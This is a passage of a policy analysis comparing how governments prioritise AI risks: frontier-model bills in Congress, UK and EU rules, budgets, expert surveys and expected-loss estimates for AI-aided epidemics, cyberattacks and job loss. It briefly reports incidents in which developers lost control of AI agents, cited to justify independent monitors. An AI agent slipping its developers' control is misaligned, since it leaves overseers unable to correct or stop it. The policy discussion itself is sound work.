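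The Act also classes some uses of AI at work, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to delay the duties for these uses until December 2027 because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the newsletter AI Central. Workers will therefore wait longer for protection against unfair treatment by software, though the duties would not stop an employer from replacing them with AI.

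Britain's governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the country still relies on cooperation, with the AI Security Institute testing models by agreement with their developers. The government has been more willing to spend money than to introduce binding rules, and its spending includes funding for the AI Biosecurity Lab.

China's framework is guidance from a standards committee. It is the only instrument in the table that lists harm to employment as a risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. China does have binding rules for public chatbots and similar services, but these deal mainly with content.

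CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This requirement is modest because developers largely decide what to include in their own frameworks.

### The duties Congress is considering

Proposals for stronger federal rules mostly follow the same sequence. A law defines which developers it covers, those developers have their models tested, someone outside the developer checks the results, the developers report incidents, and the government can stop a dangerous release.

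Small differences in definitions change which models and developers the rules cover. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the computing threshold in Anthropic's proposal and in the EU, but not in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft called the Great American AI Act, which would cover only developers with revenue above $50 million. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a dangerous model would have some duties in California but none under the federal draft.

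The draft is also broader because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model stole $20 million from each of 60 banks in separate attacks, the total would be $1.2 billion. California's definition would probably exclude those thefts, while the federal draft could include them.

The main proposals differ most on who does the testing:

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
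|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and at least one outside evaluator | Government could block or reverse a release | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Private assessors | CAISI would act as a gate | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government could block | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
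| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government could block | Bipartisan discussion draft |

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the gate in OpenAI's blueprint would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test every frontier release. It also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, since government testers might be faster and more independent. If each of the five released four models a year, and each model took ten people six weeks to test, the work would take 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 26 full-time testers. An agency could hire that many, though it would compete for them with the companies it examines.

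A shortage of testers would have opposite effects under different bills. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR, developers could not release a model until somebody had approved it, so a slow agency would delay them. This gives them a reason to support a well-funded regulator. If the government can only block models, one that nobody has had time to examine may go on sale, and the public bears the risk.

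Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. The bill would require models to meet government safety standards before companies use them internally or release them, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. FRONTIER, by contrast, has no binding federal safety standards.

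SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months, so the rules would need to leave regulators free to update the tests.

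Lawmakers' proposals on state AI laws have changed considerably. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a framework that would have overridden these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would be harmful overall because it would override state laws. The three December bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

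Anthropic moved the other way, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. The criticism is consistent with the option in Anthropic's June framework that would stop a regulator from acting on its own assessment of risk.

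None of these bills is law. FRONTIER began in July as a bill with Republican sponsors, including Obernolte (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), but he had not joined Trahan's revision by early December. SAFE's three sponsors, one of them a Republican, had published only an outline by 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A narrower bill from July would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

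### Whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another

Some critics argue that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

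The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. The samples were large enough that the experiments should have detected any big distraction effect. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

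That is good evidence of how people feel after reading the news, but it doesn't show how a legislature behaves. Participants could rate every risk as very worrying, while a committee chair who schedules a hearing on bioweapons can't use the same morning for unemployment insurance. The headlines were also about the end of humanity rather than software flaws or DNA orders.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that concern about one AI risk tends to increase concern about others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public becomes more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs. If so, a campaign for safety rules might gain by mentioning jobs. But someone alarmed about losing their job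 may want retraining or a tax on AI, and campaigners would still have to persuade them to support audits of frontier models.

Supporters of different priorities have cooperated in at least one lobbying effort. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September about binding safety standards included Economic Security Project Action, a group best known for promoting cash payments to households (Americans for Responsible Innovation). The group's leaders evidently didn't think mandatory audits would hurt their main cause.

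Competition for floor time in Congress is more plausible. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Committees can work on safety and employment at the same time, but their bills then need time on the same calendar. Leaders could combine several bills in one package so that the domains advance together, but a dispute over one could then hold up the rest. So far there is little sign that safety bills have displaced labour bills, because neither kind has passed.

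### Money, staff and bills

Public budgets give a very different ranking from the list of AI instruments. These are approximate US figures for 2024, before most of the AI measures existed:

| Domain | Existing public spending | Main recent federal step linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $2.8 billion for developing and stockpiling emergency medicines and supplies | DNA screening as a condition of research funding |
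| Cyber-defence | $2.9 billion for CISA, the civilian cyber agency | Order 14409 and its clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Jobs and income | $35 billion in unemployment benefits and $1.1 billion in state grants for displaced workers | AI education and training |

By this measure, jobs and income come first by a factor of about twelve. But the total is weak evidence of anyone's priorities for AI. Unemployment benefits go automatically to people who qualify, so spending rises in a recession without any new decision. The biosecurity and cyber figures also exclude military and intelligence spending. The whole table excludes what companies spend on testing and safeguards, and a rule that costs developers $500 million would hardly appear in a public budget.

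It is also hard to separate spending on AI risks neatly from other spending, since a retraining grant may go to someone who lost a job to imports. Governments' choices between new measures are therefore a better guide to their priorities than total spending. On jobs, the administration has relied partly on goodwill, as it did in the accord. In 2025, companies and other organisations pledged free AI training and resources for students, teachers and parents, according to the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025).

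Staff numbers are a useful check on official rankings, because a count of official documents doesn't show how well staffed an agency is. CISA, the main US civilian agency for cyber-defence, lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. A few months later, Trump gave it several urgent tasks with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. Cyber-defence rose to the top of the agenda while the agency had fewer people to do the work.

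Bill counts are an even less reliable guide to priorities. GovAI found six bills on AI and employment in the year to March 2026, about as many as the main frontier safety bills, so Congress hasn't ignored workers. But the safety bills would impose strict duties on a few developers, while most of the labour bills would collect information or support training. A count treats a bill that creates a commission the same as one that lets the government stop a product launch. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also includes bills on deceptive advertising and digital impersonation, which belong to none of the four domains.

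### Why security came first

One explanation for the pattern is that officials think security risks are more serious. The White House's change of course after Claude Mythos Preview appeared offers some support for this. Bullock reports that officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but in May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House preparing to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Since this went against the officials' own inclinations, they had probably seen something that worried them.

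Officials responded first to the danger that a model had just demonstrated, rather than to the most severe one. The worst biological attack would kill far more people than the worst cyberattack, but Trump's June order omitted biology. Officials took up loss of control in the same way, after the summer's incidents. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, likewise cited developers losing control of AI agents when he called for independent monitors. Job loss has produced no comparable event, and a gradual decline in hiring does not force officials to act at any particular time.

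The other explanation, which people who would put control of AI first also give, is that security risks fall within the work of existing agencies. Every agency that Order 14409 gave tasks to could begin without a new law. An intelligence official leads the Super Intelligence Force, so it's unsurprising that its first risk report is about security.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the US also has a Labor Department and an unemployment office in every state. Those agencies existed in 2023 too, when Biden's order included labour disruption. Since then the administration and the evidence have changed much more than the agencies. The theory also doesn't easily explain why loss of control reached the agenda within months, although no agency had experience of it.

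The institutional explanation is more convincing when limited to what a president can do without Congress. A president can tell the NSA to test models and can invite six chief executives to sign a promise, but he needs Congress to extend unemployment benefits or create wage insurance. Even a president who thought job loss was just as serious might therefore act on cyber risk first.

The response to new evidence of harm to workers would help show whether the present ranking is based on evidence or on habit and convenience. If unemployment among young office workers rose sharply and Congress quickly expanded support, as it did in March 2020, the ranking would look like a response to evidence. If unemployment kept rising for a year and officials still issued only security measures, habit and convenience would be the better explanation.

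## Comparing the risks on one scale

Convenience and recent incidents may explain the order in which governments have acted. Judging whether that order is right still requires comparing an epidemic that may never happen with cyberattacks that happen every day and wages that workers may lose for years. Governments and researchers compare such risks using grids that plot likelihood against impact, expert surveys, estimates of expected loss and cost-benefit analysis.

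### Grids of likelihood and impact

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each of 95 risks, officials describe a reasonable worst case (the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes) and score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. The impact score depends on the most severe effects across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

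UK officials give a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5 to 25 percent chance and the top impact score, "catastrophic". That estimate is for pandemics in general, not for attacks that use AI. A cyberattack on water systems has the same likelihood score but a "moderate" impact score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes that level as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

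The same likelihood score implies a different annual probability for each of these two risks, because officials assess attacks over two years and other risks over five. They use the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats change quickly. A 15 percent chance over two years is about 8 percent a year, while the same chance over five years is about 3 percent a year.

Job displacement isn't on the grid. The government treats AI's gradual effects as a chronic risk and assesses chronic risks by a different method. This is reasonable for emergency planners, who need to know what to stockpile, but it means nobody can use the grid to compare layoffs with attacks.

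Grids also implicitly price human life. In an earlier edition of the register, "catastrophic" corresponded to more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. If £20 billion of damage earns the same score as 1,000 deaths, one death counts as much as £20 million of damage. At the moderate level of the 2026 register, £500 million alongside 200 deaths would imply £2.5 million per death. Officials probably didn't intend either price. The top score also has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people can score the same as one that kills a million.

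### What experts rank highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is the most recent large survey of experts on AI risks. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years.

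The experts estimated a 21 percent chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures, and a 12 percent chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. With such measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11 percent. The uncertainty is much larger than that one-point gap, since the 95 percent range around the 21 percent figure ran from 15 to almost 28. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, although only 27 percent chose them.

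Risks with similar chances of causing a catastrophe can differ in how much harm they would do. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. These thresholds equate one death with $100,000, less than a hundredth of the value US transport officials use. If experts counted lost earnings as financial loss, 1.2 million displaced workers each losing $84,000 over 20 years, Davis and von Wachter's lower estimate, would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent.

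The survey also can't rank biosecurity against cyber-defence, because it puts biological weapons, malware and autonomous weapons in one category. Another limit is that people who specialise in AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Forecasting research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do.

Surveys covering all kinds of risk give a different order. In the newest, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in October, AI and big data topped the experts' ranking for the first time, up from fourth a year earlier. Cyber risks came fourth, and neither pandemics nor unemployment had its own entry in the top ten. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in January, respondents ranked cyber insecurity 6th over the next two years, lack of economic opportunity or unemployment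 13th and infectious diseases 27th. They ranked harm from AI 30th over two years but 5th over ten.

The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and found that the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics had fallen more than for any other risk. Yet British officials still count a pandemic among the country's most significant risks. Another pandemic is no less likely just because six years have passed since COVID-19 began, so these surveys probably measure how much attention people pay to a risk as much as how dangerous it is. They are weak evidence for giving biosecurity a lower priority.

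### Expected losses, with the inputs labelled

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. Adding deaths to financial losses requires a dollar value for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts this value at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

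This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The example below uses $13 million. Using the 2025 value instead would raise its figures for deaths by about 9 percent.

The epidemic probability is the rise in yearly risk that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test. The job figures are assumptions, and the $12,000 is a fifth of a $60,000 salary. The cyber figures come from the British scenario of an attack on water systems, converted at $1.30 to the pound.

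| Input | Epidemic | Job displacement | Attack on British water systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1.2 percentage points added by AI (expert survey) | Certain (assumed) | 7.5%, from the middle of the two-year range (official) |
| People affected | 100,000 deaths (minimum in the survey) | 1 million workers (assumed) | 200 deaths (official upper limit) |
| Value per person | $13 million (official, rounded) | $12,000 a year (assumed) | $13 million (official, rounded) |
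| Other costs | Left out | Left out | $650 million (assumed, within the official range) |
| Expected yearly loss | 1,200 deaths, or $16 billion | $12 billion | 15 deaths and $49 million, or $0.24 billion in all |

The epidemic and job figures are close, but the cyber figure isn't comparable with them. It covers only one kind of attack in one country, leaves out everyday crime, and includes the risk that would exist without AI. About 64 scenarios of that size would add up to the epidemic figure, which is conceivable across all industries and countries. A proper comparison would need a good estimate of how much AI adds to total cyber losses each year, and none exists. The small cyber figure therefore doesn't justify ranking cyber-defence last.

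Other plausible inputs give very different results. If the epidemic would kill 10 million people but AI adds only a tenth as much probability, or 0.12 percentage points, the expected loss is 12,000 deaths a year, or about $156 billion. If AI displaces 10 million workers instead of one million, they lose $120 billion a year. With the smaller epidemic and the larger layoffs, the loss from layoffs is more than seven times the loss from the epidemic. With the larger epidemic and the smaller layoffs, the epidemic loss is thirteen times as large.

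The job figure also includes only one year's lost pay, while the epidemic figure includes the whole value of each life in the year of death. A fairer comparison would include the long-term losses of workers laid off in one year. At $84,000 per worker, a million displaced workers would lose $84 billion, more than five times the loss from the smaller epidemic. Many of the workers AI affects are young and would lose less than the established employees on whom that estimate is based, but the correction is still large enough to matter.

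*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also estimates 12,000 extra deaths a year, using a more detailed method. It models attacks by individuals or very small groups, multiplying estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. It then assumes that AI has enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and could also help plan the attack. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. Over two years, that increase would move the risk up one band on the British grid.

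Righetti puts the cost at about $100 billion, which implies roughly $8 million per life. At $13 million per life, the cost would be $156 billion. Both figures are estimates for a possible future model without further safeguards, and Active Site's laboratory trial gave no sign that mid-2025 models provided that much help.

### What the next dollar would prevent

Even if a government knew all these losses exactly, it couldn't decide what to fund from them alone, because a large harm may be hard to reduce. Cost-benefit analysis therefore compares the harm a measure prevents with what the measure costs. Suppose spending another $1 billion on biosecurity would cut the $16 billion epidemic loss by 5 percent, or $0.8 billion, while spending it on finding work for displaced people would cut their $12 billion loss by 15 percent, or $1.8 billion. The government should then spend its next billion on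 jobs, although the epidemic causes the larger loss. The billion after that might prevent less harm, because employment offices would already have helped the people who are easiest to place.

The same reasoning applies to political effort. AI companies and DNA manufacturers support mandatory screening of DNA orders, so a law requiring it may take less of Congress's time than a new benefit that needs a new tax. A legislator could reasonably pursue the screening law first even if she thought job loss was the greater danger.

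Expert surveys seldom help with this question. Saeri and colleagues write that they ranked risks by perceived danger without weighing the costs and benefits of reducing them. Their experts expected practical measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, one of the largest reductions for any risk. But the researchers did not define the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and a higher starting probability leaves more room for a reduction.

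Working through one measure from each domain shows which figures are missing.

In the biosecurity scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory DNA screening, to lower the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. That would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth about $11 billion. The comparison still lacks a figure for the cost. Staff to review DNA orders would probably be cheap, but the total should also include the extra computing for the safeguards and the medical research that the safeguards delay.

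For cyber-defence, suppose Britain employed 200 engineers to secure its water companies, at $200,000 each including overheads. This would cost $40 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented about a sixth of the $240 million expected loss. The cost is easy to estimate, but nobody knows how much each engineer would reduce the chance of a successful attack.

Wage insurance that replaced half of a $12,000 annual loss for a million workers would pay out $6 billion a year. If it paid for itself, as in the US study of older workers that Anthropic cites, governments should adopt it wherever jobs rank among their priorities. But evidence is lacking that it would do so for younger people, or in occupations where AI has removed most of the vacancies. Much of the $6 billion is also a transfer from taxpayers to workers, so it spreads a loss rather than preventing one, as a good software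 patch or a blocked DNA order would.

### Judgements of value

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about the ranking because they value the outcomes differently. Putting a dollar value on a life already requires one such judgement. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice those of adults, but it abandoned that rule in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. If half the victims of the smaller epidemic were children, the old rule would raise its expected loss from $16 billion to about $23 billion.

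**Whether lost income is comparable with death.** At $13 million per life, one death counts as much as about 1,100 people each losing $12,000. Some people think no amount of lost income can equal a death. They can report the two harms separately, as 1,200 deaths and a million poorer workers, but a government with one budget still has to decide how much to spend on preventing each.

Job losses could rank above the epidemic even if deaths are counted separately, because Sullivan and von Wachter's Pennsylvania study suggests a few extra deaths per thousand laid-off workers in the first year. At two per thousand, a million displaced workers would mean 2,000 deaths, more than the 1,200 expected from the smaller epidemic. Valued at $13 million each, those deaths would come to $26 billion, over twice the year's lost earnings. The effect could be much smaller for a 23-year-old who can't find a first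 office job than for the long-serving employees in that study, but leaving these deaths out amounts to assuming there are none.

A simple total of gains and losses ignores who bears the losses. If a worker loses $12,000 a year and her former employer and its customers gain $20,000, the total shows only a benefit of $8,000. Many economists give more weight to a dollar gained or lost by someone with less money. If each of the worker's dollars counts twice, her loss counts as $24,000 and the change does more harm than good.

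Counting only a country's own citizens changes the comparison even more. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. If deaths were spread evenly across the world and the US government counted only Americans, the smaller epidemic's expected loss would fall from $16 billion to less than $0.7 billion. By this measure, a million displaced American workers would be a far larger problem. Few people would defend ignoring foreign deaths entirely, but governments often come close to doing so when they set national budgets.

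The people who bear the loss can seldom prevent it. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as most responsible. That is a good reason to make developers pay for safeguards, whichever domain takes priority.

If later payments replaced half of the workers' lost income, their $12 billion loss would fall to $6 billion, whereas no payment could reverse deaths from an epidemic. This difference favours preventing epidemics first, but only to the extent that governments actually compensate workers.

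**Aversion to catastrophe.** In an expected-loss calculation, a 0.12 percent yearly chance of 10 million deaths counts the same as 12,000 certain deaths a year. Many people would pay more to avoid the first. One reason is that an epidemic on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and interrupt food supplies, causing more additional damage per death. An analyst can add that damage to the total. Any extra weight beyond that is a value judgement, since a death is no worse for the victim when others die too. Counting each death in such a disaster twice would raise the larger epidemic's expected loss from $156 billion to $312 billion.

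### Whether invented probabilities are better than none

The best argument against these calculations is that some of the probabilities are invented. Nobody has counted how many people would try to start an epidemic if they could, so Righetti had to rely on judgement. He assumed about 0.3 attempts a year for every million trained laboratory biologists able to make one. His estimate of 14,000 expected deaths has a 90 percent range from 1,200 to 305,000, but officials who quote the middle figure may leave out the range.

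OpenAI counts losses of $100 billion as severe harm. Righetti's middle estimate, that AI would add about 12,000 deaths a year, only just reaches that level. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimates were about 6,000 deaths a year, or about $50 billion at the same value per life. A company that relied on middle estimates could therefore impose or omit a safeguard because of a twofold difference, even though the estimates are uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

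Unlike floods and earthquakes, attackers also react to defences. If a government protects its power stations because they have the highest expected loss, a hostile state may attack water systems instead, and the old probabilities would then be wrong. Righetti himself notes that two researchers used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

Defenders of the calculations reply that any budget ranks risks anyway. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion a year on a programme that would halve the added risk of an epidemic killing 100,000 people. If it values a life at $13 million, the refusal makes sense only if it thinks AI adds less than about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly risk. The budget depends on that belief whether or not officials state it, but others can check it or ask officials to defend it only if they do.

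This reply shows that governments can't avoid ranking risks, but not that numerical estimates will help them do it better. Estimates help most when a wide range of them supports the same decision. Even if the experts overstated the benefit of safeguards and DNA screening a hundredfold, the combination would still prevent about $110 million of expected harm a year, so it would be worth adopting at a cost of $50 million. The ranking of epidemics and job loss is much less stable, because it reverses when someone chooses a different scenario, counts a worker's losses over 20 years or counts only American deaths.
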